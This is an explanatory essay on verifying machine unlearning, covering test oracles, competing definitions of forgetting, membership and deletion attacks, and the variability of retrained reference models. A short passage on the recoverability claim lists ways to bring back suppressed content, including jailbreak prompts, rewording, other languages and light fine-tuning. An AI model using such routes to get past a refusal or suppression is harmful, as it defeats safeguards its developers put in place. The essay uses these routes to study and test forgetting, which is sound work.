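# Testing whether a trained model has forgotten data when no perfect check exists

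## Why it is hard to check that a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning means removing particular training data, and its effects, from a trained model. Much of the demand comes from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which give people a right to have their personal data erased. Developers also want to remove records that turned out to be biased or wrong. Many unlearning procedures exist, but for most large models nobody has a perfect way to check that they worked.

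The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records on half a million participants, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. Participants may withdraw at any time. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reprinted an e-mail in which the Biobank told one of them that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers should stop using their data.

Suppose the researchers had already trained a neural network on those records to diagnose a disease. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes three roles in such a case. The participant is the data owner, who asks for her data to be removed. The research group is the model provider, which alters the model and declares that it has forgotten the data. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a hired third party or the participant herself,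 must then judge whether that claim is true.

The withdrawn records make up the forget set, and everyone else's records the retain set. The provider starts from the original model, which was trained on both, and hands over an unlearned model. Xue and colleagues write the auditor's task as a function V(w′, D), where w′ is the unlearned model and D is the forget set. V equals 1 if no influence of the forget set is detectable in the model, and 0 otherwise. A test too weak to detect any influence therefore returns 1 even if the forget set still affects the model.

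### Why deleting the record leaves the model as it was

The provider will begin by deleting the records from the database. For a few kinds of model, this is almost all that is needed. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new patient by looking up the most similar patients on file, so deleting a record from the files also removes it from the model. After training, a neural network computes its answers from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, without consulting the training data. Deleting records from the database does not change the weights. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), points out that an attacker may still extract information about the deleted person from the trained model.

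Could the provider subtract the record's contribution from the weights? An earlier work of the same name, by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explains why this is so hard. Training proceeds in small steps. At step t the algorithm takes a batch of examples B(t), computes the gradient g of the model's error on that batch (the direction in which the error grows fastest), and moves the weights w a little the other way:

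w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), B(t))

Here η is the learning rate, a small constant. Suppose the participant's record is in the batch at step 100. It changes the weights w(101). The algorithm computes the next gradient at those changed weights, so step 101 and every later step also change, even if no later batch contains the record. Subtracting the one gradient to which the record contributed would not undo these later changes.

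The auditor also cannot tell from the finished weights which data the model was trained on. Training starts from random weights and takes the batches in random order, and on parallel hardware even the timing of the processors can change the result. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that different datasets can lead to the same weights.

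### Exact and approximate unlearning

The direct remedy is to discard the model and train a new one, the retrained reference, from scratch on the retain set alone. Ginart and colleagues used this reference to define exact deletion. Let A be the training algorithm, A(D) the model it produces from dataset D, and D₋ᵢ the dataset D without record i. A deletion operation R is exact if, for every dataset D and every record i, R(D, A(D), i) and A(D₋ᵢ) have the same distribution.

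Because training is random, the definition compares distributions over models. Unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would, but it need not match any particular retrained model. This is a sensible requirement for a procedure, but it is hard for an auditor to check, because the auditor receives only one model. Just as one roll cannot show that a die is fair, one model cannot show that the procedure that produced it has the right distribution.

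Exact unlearning is possible without retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into separate shards, trained one model on each shard, and combined the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. Each record is in only one shard, so removing it requires retraining only that shard's model. They also fed each shard to its model in slices and saved the weights before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last save before the model saw the record.

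With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a simple dataset called Purchase, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy (how often the true label was among the model's top five answers) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a network already trained on other images reduced the drop to about 2 points.

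Sharding has two further limits. The provider must choose the design before training, so it doesn't help someone whose record has already been used to train an ordinary network. The guarantee also covers only deletion requests that do not depend on the models already published. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains this second limit and modifies the scheme to also cover people who withdraw because of what a released model does.

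Approximate unlearning requires only that the distribution of unlearned models be close to that of retrained models or, more loosely, that the unlearned model behave much like a retrained one. The provider might fine-tune the original model on the forget set with wrong labels, or run gradient ascent on it, which adjusts the weights to increase the error on those records. Either method takes far less compute than retraining. But after retraining on the retain set, the provider can argue that training cannot have drawn on the record because the record was absent. Approximate methods don't support that argument. Some have a proved bound that partly replaces it, but without one, somebody has to test the unlearned model.

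### The oracle problem

Software engineers met this difficulty decades earlier. A tester needs some way to decide whether a program's result is right, which engineers call a test oracle. It may be a specification, a table of worked answers, or a person who knows the subject. Some programs have no oracle. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) deals with programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know.

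*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys what testers do in such cases. One option is a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written independently by a different team. The tester runs both versions on the same input and looks for disagreement. Another option is a metamorphic relation, a rule that must hold between several outputs of one program even though nobody knows what any single output should be. The paper's example is a program p that computes the exponential function eˣ. The tester may not know the value of e to the power 0.3, but p(0.3) times p(−0.3) must equal 1.

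A program that breaks the rule by more than rounding error is faulty, but a faulty program can also obey it. For example, a program that computes 2ˣ by mistake passes, as does one that returns 1 for every input.

Barr and colleagues compare a tester's oracle with an imagined "ground truth" that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound unlearning test passes some models that still rely on the forget set, while an incomplete one fails some models that have forgotten it. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

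"The model has forgotten Z" is a claim of this sort. Suppose the auditor gives the disease model the record of a participant who withdrew, and the model returns the correct diagnosis. The record may still influence the weights, or the retain set may hold so many similar patients that a model trained without this one would give the same answer. A wrong diagnosis doesn't show that the model has forgotten the record either, because careless unlearning can damage a model without removing anything in particular. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) makes the general point that a model that has forgotten the target and a model that still depends on it may return the same prediction on every ordinary test input. An ordinary oracle judges whether a diagnosis is correct, but the auditor needs to know whether it depends on the participant's record. No dataset has a label for that, because the answer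 depends on what the model would have returned after a training run that never took place.

So the auditor has to use the tester's indirect methods. Where retraining is practical, the retrained reference serves as a pseudo-oracle, but its output varies from run to run, so the comparison has to be statistical. Without a retrained reference, the auditor checks whether the relations expected between outputs hold. If the target is a record, the model should respond to it as it responds to similar records that it never saw. If the target is a feature, such as a patient's address, changing it should not affect the prediction, either directly or through other features.

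The right relation thus depends on what "forgotten" means, and people use the word in more than one sense. Xue and colleagues cite a study by Jeon and co-authors in which a model could pass one verification criterion and fail another.

### What deployment takes away from the tester

Unlike a laboratory, an auditor of a working system usually cannot reduce the oracle problem by spending money on it. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) treats unlearning as a branch of software quality assurance and starts from the conditions in which such audits take place.

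Many models can be reached only through a programming interface (API), which accepts an input and returns an output. This black-box access rules out what Xue and colleagues call parametric verification, in which the auditor measures how much the unlearned model's weights differ from those of a model that never saw the forget set. The auditor must rely on behavioural verification, which uses only the model's responses and which Xue and colleagues consider less reliable.

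A tight budget rules out retraining a reference model without the forget set, which removes both a pseudo-oracle and a baseline for interpreting test results. If a model recognises 60% of the forget set, that figure means little unless we know how much of the set a model trained without those records would recognise. Training such a model would have been the cheapest way to find out.

Query limits reduce how much an auditor can test. Mazhar and Galhotra say that a comprehensive test may need thousands of probes for a single data point, and that language models allow even more possible prompts. The number of queries also depends heavily on the method. In the experiments in *CAFÉ*, the paper's own method took between 6,240 and 31,200 queries to audit 240 test cases, or 26 to 130 per case. SHAP, a standard technique that assigns each input feature a share of the prediction, needed about 2.5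 million, or more than 10,000 per case. That makes SHAP impractical for an auditor who pays for each query or whom the provider limits to a few thousand a day.

The training data may also be unavailable. Xu and colleagues observe that retraining may be impossible in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Missing data makes testing harder too. Many behavioural tests run the forgotten records through the model and examine its responses, so the tester must hold a copy of the data that the provider had to erase, or ask the owner to supply it again.

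Finally, the audit has to be repeated. Deletion requests keep arriving, and providers handle them in batches. Each batch or new release produces a different model, to which the earlier result may not apply. Software teams have a similar problem with every update and use regression tests, which treat the previous version of the program as the oracle for the new one. This works for the retain set, where the model should behave as before, but not for the forget set, because the previous version had not yet forgotten that data.

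### Four properties of a usable test

Mazhar and Galhotra use these conditions to derive four properties that a practical test should have. Their example is a lung-disease model that has learned to associate Hospital A with higher risk because it treats more severe cases. A regulator orders the provider to make the model forget which hospital a patient attended.

The test should be thorough, finding every practically relevant form of residual reliance. Even if the model no longer uses the hospital's name, the patient's postcode or the scanner's settings may still identify the hospital, so the test should check for these too. The test should also be debuggable, so that when a model fails, the provider can see which route the influence takes and repair it. Finally, it should use few enough resources to be repeated for every batch or release, and it should need only black-box access.

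These demands compete. A test needs more queries for each additional route it examines, and more again to find out which route is responsible. In *CAFÉ*, detecting residual reliance without diagnosing it took 81% to 92% fewer queries than the full audit, so adding the diagnosis multiplied the number of queries by about 5 to 12. Black-box access makes both thoroughness and diagnosis harder, because an auditor who cannot look for the scanner's traces inside the network has to infer them from outputs. Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge that it reduces both unless the tester has outside knowledge, in their case a map of which features influence which others. Such a map also takes effort to produce, and it can be wrong.

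They call the four properties necessary conditions, which seems too strong for black-box access. A hospital that checks its own model has the weights, and a regulator with legal powers might too, so neither has a reason to ignore the better evidence the weights provide. The requirement is really meant for an outside auditor who does not trust the provider.

Thoroughness guards against passing a model that has not forgotten, but none of the four properties guards against failing a model that has. *CAFÉ* reports experiments in which several existing checks raised alarms on correctly unlearned models. A test that failed every model would never miss residual reliance, but it would make providers repeat work they had already done properly, at every batch and every release.

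## What "no longer relies on the data" can mean

Nobody can say whether an alarm is false without first saying what forgetting would have been. A provider who declares that a model no longer relies on some data may be making any of four claims:

- **Counterfactual:** the model is like one that never trained on the data.
- **Membership:** nobody can tell that the data was in the training set.
- **Recoverability:** nobody can get the information out of the model.
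- **Causal:** changing the information does not change the model's output.

In ordinary speech these sound like one promise, but the same model can satisfy some of them and violate others.

### The counterfactual claim

Approximate unlearning needs a measure of how close to retraining is close enough. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, give the usual one, called certified unlearning. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, F the forget set, R the retain set and U the unlearning procedure. U is (ε, δ)-certified if there is a reference algorithm A′ such that, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

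Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A′(R) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A′(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

S stands for any property a model either has or lacks, such as being more than 90% confident of the withdrawn participant's diagnosis. Unlearning and retraining are both random, so each produces a model with that property in some share of runs. The inequalities limit how far apart the two shares can be. Suppose retraining produces such a model in 10% of runs and δ is 0. If ε is 0.1, the share for unlearning must be between about 9% and 11%. If ε is 3, it can be anywhere from about 0.5% to 96%, so the guarantee is very weak.

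The term δ allows rare exceptions. With δ at 0.01, a provider could return the original model unchanged in one run in a hundred and still meet the definition, so δ has to be very small.

The claim also depends on the choice of reference algorithm A′. If A′ could be anything, a provider could answer every request with untrained random weights and achieve an ε of 0. The claim is meaningful only if A′ is a training procedure that produces a useful model, and normally it is ordinary training on the retain set.

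A tester who can run unlearning and retraining many times may be able to refute the claim. Suppose the tester's rule classifies 50% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones as "trained on this record". If δ is 0, ε must be at least ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3, regardless of what the provider claimed. Sarmasarkar and colleagues base their audit on this reasoning. A low result shows only that this particular rule detected little difference between the unlearned and retrained models.

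### The membership claim

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Suppose an observer has the participant's record and thinks the original training was equally likely to have included it or not. The membership claim is true if nothing the observer sees lets them guess noticeably better than chance.

The counterfactual claim is enough if the observer sees only the unlearned model. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, no guess can then be right more than 52.5% of the time. But many observers will also have used the original model and can compare the two. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate the problem with an exact sum. Say a clinic publishes its patients' total debt, and Alice then has her figure deleted. The clinic publishes a new total, exactly what it would have computed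 without her, so ε is 0. Anyone who noted the old total can subtract the new one and learn what Alice owes.

A neural network does not reveal its data so directly, but comparing the models from before and after unlearning still helps an attacker. According to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), access to both models adds membership information whenever unlearning changes the model's behaviour differently on members and non-members. Unlearning very likely does this, since its purpose is to change how the model treats particular members.

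Deletion can expose people who stayed. Suppose five people supply the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a service publishes the median, 6. If the person with 10 withdraws, the median becomes 4 (taking the lower of the middle two values), which reveals a second person's value. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for one task an algorithm can perform once with good privacy, exact retraining after every deletion lets an attacker who controls a few records rebuild almost the whole dataset.

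One could require protection against observers who watched throughout. Cohen and colleagues show that the existing definitions that do so rule out even an exact sum, or a bulletin board where people post messages and later take them down. So anyone making a membership claim has to specify which observer they mean.

### The recoverability claim

In this sense, a model no longer relies on the data if someone with a stated kind of access and stated resources has no practical way to get the information out of it. The most obvious way to try is to ask directly. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) lists others that have brought back supposedly forgotten content: rewording the question, asking in another language, and using jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a refusal. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model a little, store its weights at lower precision, or manipulate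 its internal activations.

No experiment covers "any practical route", so a tested recoverability claim applies only to the attacks that were tried. Its truth also doesn't depend on where the model got the information. If an attack recovers the participant's diagnosis, the claim is false, even if the model inferred the diagnosis from other people's records.

### The causal claim

The causal claim usually concerns an attribute of the input, such as a loan applicant's ethnicity. Mazhar and Galhotra test it by changing the attribute, Z, along with whatever Z affects in the world, and comparing the model's outputs before and after. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and f the model's score, the average of |f(x′) − f(x)| over many inputs should be below a threshold the tester sets.

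We can ask the same about a fact in the training data. Would the model answer differently if the fact, and every page that reports it, had been different? Queries alone cannot answer this, because the fact and the pages would have to change before training.

A related condition doesn't require a map of what follows from what. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) defines a model as having unlearned Z if its output is statistically independent of Z. It measures departures from independence by mutual information, the amount that the output tells an observer about Z, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The mutual information limits how accurately anyone can guess Z from the output. For example, if Z has two equally common values and the mutual information is 0.02 nats, nobody can guess correctly more than about 60% of the time.

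### Four hard cases

The table applies the four claims to cases in which they disagree. It assumes that the observer sees only the unlearned model.

| Case | Counterfactual | Membership | Recoverability | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three retained pages also state the deleted fact | Holds if the model states the fact as often as a retrained one would | Holds: the other pages explain the answer | Fails: anyone can ask | Fails: a different fact would have changed the pages and the answer |
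| The model refuses to give an answer it still holds | Fails unless a retrained model would also refuse | Fails if only the targeted questions bring a refusal | Fails: other routes reach the answer | Holds for the refused question: the refusal is the same whatever the answer |
| The model does worse on the forgotten examples than one that never saw them | Fails | Fails if the observer knows how unseen examples score | Can hold, unless the errors give the answer away | Fails: other examples would have left errors elsewhere |
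| The attribute is gone from the inputs, but the postcode predicts it | Holds if the provider retrained without the attribute | Unaffected: nobody's record has left the training set | Fails if outputs help someone guess the attribute | Fails if the attribute influences the postcode; holds if only the postcode influences the attribute |

Suppose a councillor has a news article about his unpaid debts removed from a language model's training data, but three other articles on the same debts remain. A model retrained without the first article would still know about the debts. The unlearned model therefore has to know about them to pass the counterfactual test and not know about them to pass the recoverability test, so the provider cannot satisfy both. A model can also infer a fact that the remaining pages don't state outright. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris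 is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, which the request itself doesn't specify.

A model can score well on some tests of forgetting by refusing to answer. Many evaluations use ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, and count a lower score as better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give a partly correct or sensible answer and so score above zero. A blanket refusal brings the score close to zero, but makes the model less like the retrained one. It may also let an observer guess that data was deleted, for example if the model discusses the finances of every councillor but one.

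Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* that overshooting models are not rare. They set up a game in which an adversary receives an unlearned model and a retrained one in random order and must tell which is which. The models were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the adversary used either membership scores or the divergence from the original model's predictions. Across four unlearning methods, the adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was an entire class. The three methods without a formal guarantee mostly pushed the membership scores of the forgotten images below those of images that a model had never seen. An attacker who knows what a normal score looks like would notice this, although one who equates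 a low score with "not a member" would be fooled.

Such a model may no longer hold the content in any usable form. But when there are only two possible answers, overshooting can leave the information recoverable. If the disease classifier is reliably wrong about the forgotten patients, anyone can reverse its answers to get the right ones.

Whether the causal claim holds in the postcode case depends on the direction of cause and effect. Ethnicity can influence where people live, for instance through discrimination in housing. Changing an applicant's ethnicity with its consequences would then change the postcode and perhaps the loan decision, so the claim fails. But in Mazhar and Galhotra's lung-disease example, the address presumably determines the hospital. Changing the hospital would not change the patient's address, so the prediction would stay the same. Taken literally, their test would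 pass a model whose predictions still correlate with the hospital through the postcode, although they count exactly this as leakage. Such a model would fail the independence condition.

Each claim can hold while another fails. The councillor's model can satisfy the counterfactual and membership claims and still reveal his debts to anyone. The refusing model satisfies the causal claim on the refused question but still contains the answer. The overshooting model may reveal nothing about the data and still be easy to distinguish from a retrained one. A test result therefore means little unless the tester states which claim was tested, which observer a membership claim assumes, and which attacks a recoverability claim covers.

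### Marginal information instead of a retrained model

Xu and Strohmer want to replace the counterfactual claim for deleted records because an auditor can't check it. The retrained reference is random and unknown, and a provider might forge the evidence of what it trained on. Their alternative, marginal unlearning, needs only the unlearned model and the original dataset.

It works like this. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw an example from the retain set, and on tails, draw one from a pool that mixes the retain and forget sets in proportion to their sizes. Run the example through the unlearned model and show an observer only the output. The model satisfies ε-marginal unlearning if, for every set B of outputs,

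| log( Pr[tails | output ∈ B] / Pr[heads | output ∈ B] ) | ≤ ε

No output may shift the odds between the two pools by more than a factor of e^ε. For practical use, a limit μ on the mutual information between the output and the coin replaces this worst-case bound. A second limit, on the model's error on the retain set, is needed because a model that gave the same output to every input would otherwise pass.

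They also prove a link back to retraining. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to any set of outputs on the mixed pool. Then

d ≤ √½ · (√a + √b) + √(2μ) + r

Here a and b are upper limits on how much worse, on average and in nats, the unlearned and retrained models respectively predict the retain data than the best possible predictor would. The last term, r, is the difference between the retrained model's outputs on the two pools. With a and b at 0.02 and μ at 0.005, the bound is 0.3 plus r. So the two models could differ by 30 percentage points in how often they return some diagnosis, even though each tolerance looks small. Because b and r describe the retrained model, an auditor who wants this guarantee must still make assumptions about a model that nobody has trained.

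The definition offers little to the participant who withdrew from the UK Biobank. If the withdrawn records resemble those of the people who stayed, the two pools are almost the same and every model passes, including the original. Xu and Strohmer intend this, since they use "marginal" information to mean only what the forget set adds to the retain set. But a model may still have memorised her exact record, which is what membership attacks are designed to detect.

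Small forget sets are another problem. If one record in a thousand is in the forget set, the two pools differ so little that no observer can be right more than 50.05% of the time, whatever the model has memorised. The worst-case version could still detect an output that only the forgotten record produces, but the mutual information would barely change. Marginal unlearning suits a large and distinctive forget set, such as all the readings from a broken sensor. For individual deletion requests, it is a fifth claim, which an auditor can check because it is weaker than the others.

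### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Providers of language models often have another aim, which is to stop the model from saying certain things. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argued in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (December 2024) that "unlearning" had come to cover two different aims. One is removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of the model, and the other is suppression, which keeps particular content out of its outputs through further training or a filter around the model. Removal corresponds to the counterfactual claim, and suppression to a weak form of recoverability that may cover only ordinary use.

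Suppression and removal do not guarantee each other. Suppressed information may still be in the weights and may still affect what the model does, so suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires deletion of training data. After removal, the model may still produce the unwanted output. A model retrained without a certain phone number could still generate it, because it has seen many other phone numbers. A model retrained without anything about a particular person might still reveal her health status if a user supplies her address and demographic details, because it has learned from data about people like her.

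Suppression may even require the information that removal takes away. Cooper and colleagues note that an output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him, and it was probably trained on such pictures. A provider could remove Spiderman from the image generator and still have information about him elsewhere in the system.

They also doubt that retraining is as clear a standard as it sounds, because someone must decide which data to leave out. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove much that people wanted to keep. The counterfactual claim is exact once the forget set has been chosen, but it doesn't specify which data belongs in that set.

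Cooper and colleagues later published the argument as a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They accept that people now use "unlearning" for both aims, though they think suppression has more in common with alignment, which means training models to behave as their developers want. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for the counterfactual claim, so refusal training, fact editing and output filters would all need other names. They argue that requests such as "forget how to make bombs" do not identify any training data. Someone has to make a policy decision about whether such a request covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

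The complaint applies most strongly to benchmarks. TOFU, a widely used test for language models, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later papers used it without the retrained model and counted failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. WMDP, which asks questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, never had a forget set in the strict sense and measures how far accuracy falls. This is a reasonable measure if the aim is safety, but it doesn't show whether the model resembles one that never saw particular documents.

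The drawback of reserving the word is that hardly any provider of a large language model could show that it applies. But the counterfactual claim covers effects of the data that can remain after answers are blocked. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions, whose provider must then unlearn them. The provider could easily stop the model from answering the questions in that dataset, but the model might still be better at mathematics in general because it was trained on the solutions. It may keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too, and nobody knows whether it would until somebody trains one.

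## The retrained model as a standard, and its faults

A retrained model's knowledge can come only from the retain set or from chance, which is why Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, count retraining as clearly successful unlearning.

### How far the error should rise

The retrained model also provides a stopping point for the many unlearning procedures that raise a model's error on the forget set. The error on a forgotten photograph should rise only to the level that a model trained without it would reach, and this level differs from one photograph to the next. Without the retrained model, a provider would have to guess these levels, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. When they tracked the popular SCRUB procedure on CIFAR-10, different images reached their targets at different times. Many then overshot because the procedure was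 still working on the others.

For some records, the error should hardly rise after deletion. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, use "deletion floor" for the average error on a deleted record after the model is retrained without it. They generated families of similar artificial data points, deleted one point and retrained. When no other members of its family were in the data, the median error on the deleted point was 0.326 times the model's ordinary test error. With one other member left, the figure fell to 0.041, and with fifteen it was 0.020. An auditor who saw such a small error and had no retrained model to compare it with might well conclude that the model still remembered the point.

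*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers models that handle more than one kind of input, such as images and text. The retrained model still answered 77–85% of the questions about the forget set correctly, because some answers follow from retained data. A provider who pushed accuracy below that range would make the model less like the retrained model it is supposed to match.

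Polat and colleagues connect the floor to ε, the bound in certified unlearning. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the floor is 0.1 and δ is 0, a procedure with an ε of 0.1 must leave an average error between about 0.09 and 0.11. A provider who wants the model to do badly on the record, with an average error of 0.5, needs an ε of at least ln 5, or about 1.6. So no provider can promise both a close match to retraining and a high error on a record that the retrained model predicts well.

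### Two retrainings give two different models

In practice, each retraining gives a slightly different model, although we have so far treated the reference as one model with one set of answers. An auditor needs to know how much the retrained models differ.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much retrained models differ from one another, using small language models that they had taught invented facts. For each of five model families, they chose one test case, retrained the reference model three times, independently and without the facts being tested, and compared the runs' scores on each fact. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the right answer, in nats, so a lower score means that the model gives the answer more probability. The difference at the 90th percentile, which one fact in ten exceeded, ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families,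 with a median of 0.93, and was largest for Qwen.

If an auditor has only one retrained model as a reference and an unlearned model scores 0.6 nats away from it, the auditor cannot call the unlearned model different, because a second retraining could easily land that far away in any of the five families. A gap of 2 nats is unlikely to be retraining noise where the tolerance is 0.93, but it is within the noise in Qwen. These limits are rough, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge, because three runs of one test case cannot give a precise estimate of a 90th percentile.

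An auditor who applied such a limit to each fact separately would also raise false alarms. If each of four facts has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit by luck, and the facts vary independently, about 34% of correctly retrained models would fail on at least one.

Noise can also make a test too easy to pass. Yang and Yeung accepted an unlearned model only if its typical score on the forgotten facts was within its family's tolerance of the reference. The model also had to pass several other checks, whose limits depended on the same tolerance. Of 820 models, 38 passed, and 29 of those were from the Qwen family. Qwen's training was the hardest to repeat, and so many of its models probably passed because its limits were so wide. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four models passed.

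The obvious remedy is to retrain more reference models. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers without the forget set and used the differences between them to set an interval for normal variation. They then resampled the ten models 10,000 times and counted how often an unlearned model fell outside the interval. They treated 95% or more as a detected difference, 5% or less as no sign of one, and anything in between as inconclusive. A separate retrained model served as a control. The researchers considered a model outside the interval inconsistent with retraining, but did not take a result inside it as proof of forgetting. Georgiev and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones on each input, but few auditors could afford either approach.

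The original model varies too. Its training also began from random weights, and an unlearning procedure may work well on one original model and badly on another trained on the same data. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. If a study uses I training seeds and J unlearning seeds for each, the variance of its average result is

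variance = (1/I) · (T + U/J)

Here T is the variance due to training and U the variance due to unlearning. For UNSIR, a method that damages the forgotten class with noise and then repairs the rest of the model, T averaged 38.6 and U 22.9 for accuracy on the forgotten class, in squared percentage points. One original model with ten unlearning runs therefore gives a standard error of about 6.4 points, while ten original models with one run each give about 2.5. Extra runs from a single original model cannot bring the standard error below 6.2, because they do not reduce the contribution of T. If a method always gives the same result from the same starting model, extra runs add no information.

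In these experiments the retrained baseline usually varied less than the unlearned models did. This result and Yang and Yeung's noisy references don't necessarily conflict, because the measurements are different. Lanyon and colleagues measured accuracy over whole classes, which averages out much of the variation on single images. A classifier trained without a class also never learns to predict it, so its accuracy on that class should be close to zero in every run. Retrained models can therefore have stable class accuracy and still vary on the one record that a participant has withdrawn.

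Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test of a one-billion-parameter language model on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Across only five training seeds, the forgetting scores for gradient ascent covered nearly the benchmark's full range. A good published result from one starting model is therefore weak evidence of how well the same procedure worked on another provider's model.

### Which retraining?

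Using more retrained reference models would average out the effect of random seeds, but evaluators would still have to choose how to train them. They usually run the original training algorithm on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary, since another algorithm or an average of several models would also work.

The choice is harder for language models because developers train them in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a provider applies the same unlearning procedure to two models that went through the same stages in different orders. They consider "local" procedures, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

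They prove for a simple linear model that gradient ascent drives the two models apart exponentially. A case with one weight and one example shows why. The model predicts its weight w, the correct answer is y, and the error is (w − y)². Each step of gradient ascent with step size η changes w to w + 2η(w − y), so the gap between two models with different weights grows by a factor of 1 + 2η at every step. If η is 0.05 and the weights start 0.1 apart, they are about 11.7 apart after 50 steps, so the two models cannot both be close to the same reference.

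A fairer standard would give each model its own reference, retrained in the same order as that model. Gradient ascent would still fail if it ran for long enough, because the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing while the gap between the two references stays fixed. The auditor would also need to know the training order, which outsiders often don't.

Yu and colleagues found the same dependence in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model on the same four datasets, changing the position of the safety data each time, and then made the models unlearn it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the safe refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also varied by more than 20%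 with the order. The proof and the experiments do not cover procedures that also use the retain set, or training designed in advance to allow deletion. They are a stronger objection to a common family of methods than to retraining itself, but they show that "the model trained on the retain set" is an incomplete description of a reference.

Even a retrained reference model may keep a trace of the deleted record. In their tests on crystal data, Polat and colleagues refitted the model's weights without the record but reused input scaling they had computed with the record included. They disclose this, and the effect of one record among tens of thousands is presumably tiny. But a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into units, or a pretrained image network could carry forgotten data into a reference in the same way.

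### The questions decide what the comparison can find

Even with a good reference model, auditors need a good set of test inputs. They compare two models by giving both the same inputs, and models that agree on these may differ on others. The preprint by Yang and Yeung tests this most directly.

They started with open language models from five families, with about 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and trained them further on invented facts. Each fact links a made-up subject to a made-up object, so it could not have been in the models' earlier training data. Each test case had four facts in the forget set and another four in the retain set. Training used three phrasings of each fact, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. To build the reference, they repeated the same training without the four forget facts.

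Because the provider should keep four of the facts, it can't simply restore the model from before the extra training. That model knew none of the facts, so restoring it would also remove the four that should be kept. Nine model versions and five random seeds gave 45 test cases, which the paper calls model-seed cells. Several unlearning methods at various settings produced 16 or 20 candidates per cell, and 820 in all.

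Yang and Yeung first judged the candidates in the usual way, by how closely their answers matched the reference on the phrasings used in training. They then tried paraphrases not used in training or unlearning. On the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, the candidates that had matched the reference well enough scored an average of 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). A lower score means more probability on the right answer, so these models still held the facts.

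The size of the difference in probability is hard to determine because the scores are averages over several phrasings of each fact, and the paper doesn't specify whether the log-likelihood covers the whole answer or is an average per token (a word or piece of a word). If it covers the whole answer, 2.82 nats means that the model typically gave the right answer about 17 times the probability it would have given if it had never learned the fact. If it is an average per token, the factor of 17 applies to each token, so the factor for a three-token answer would be about 4,700.

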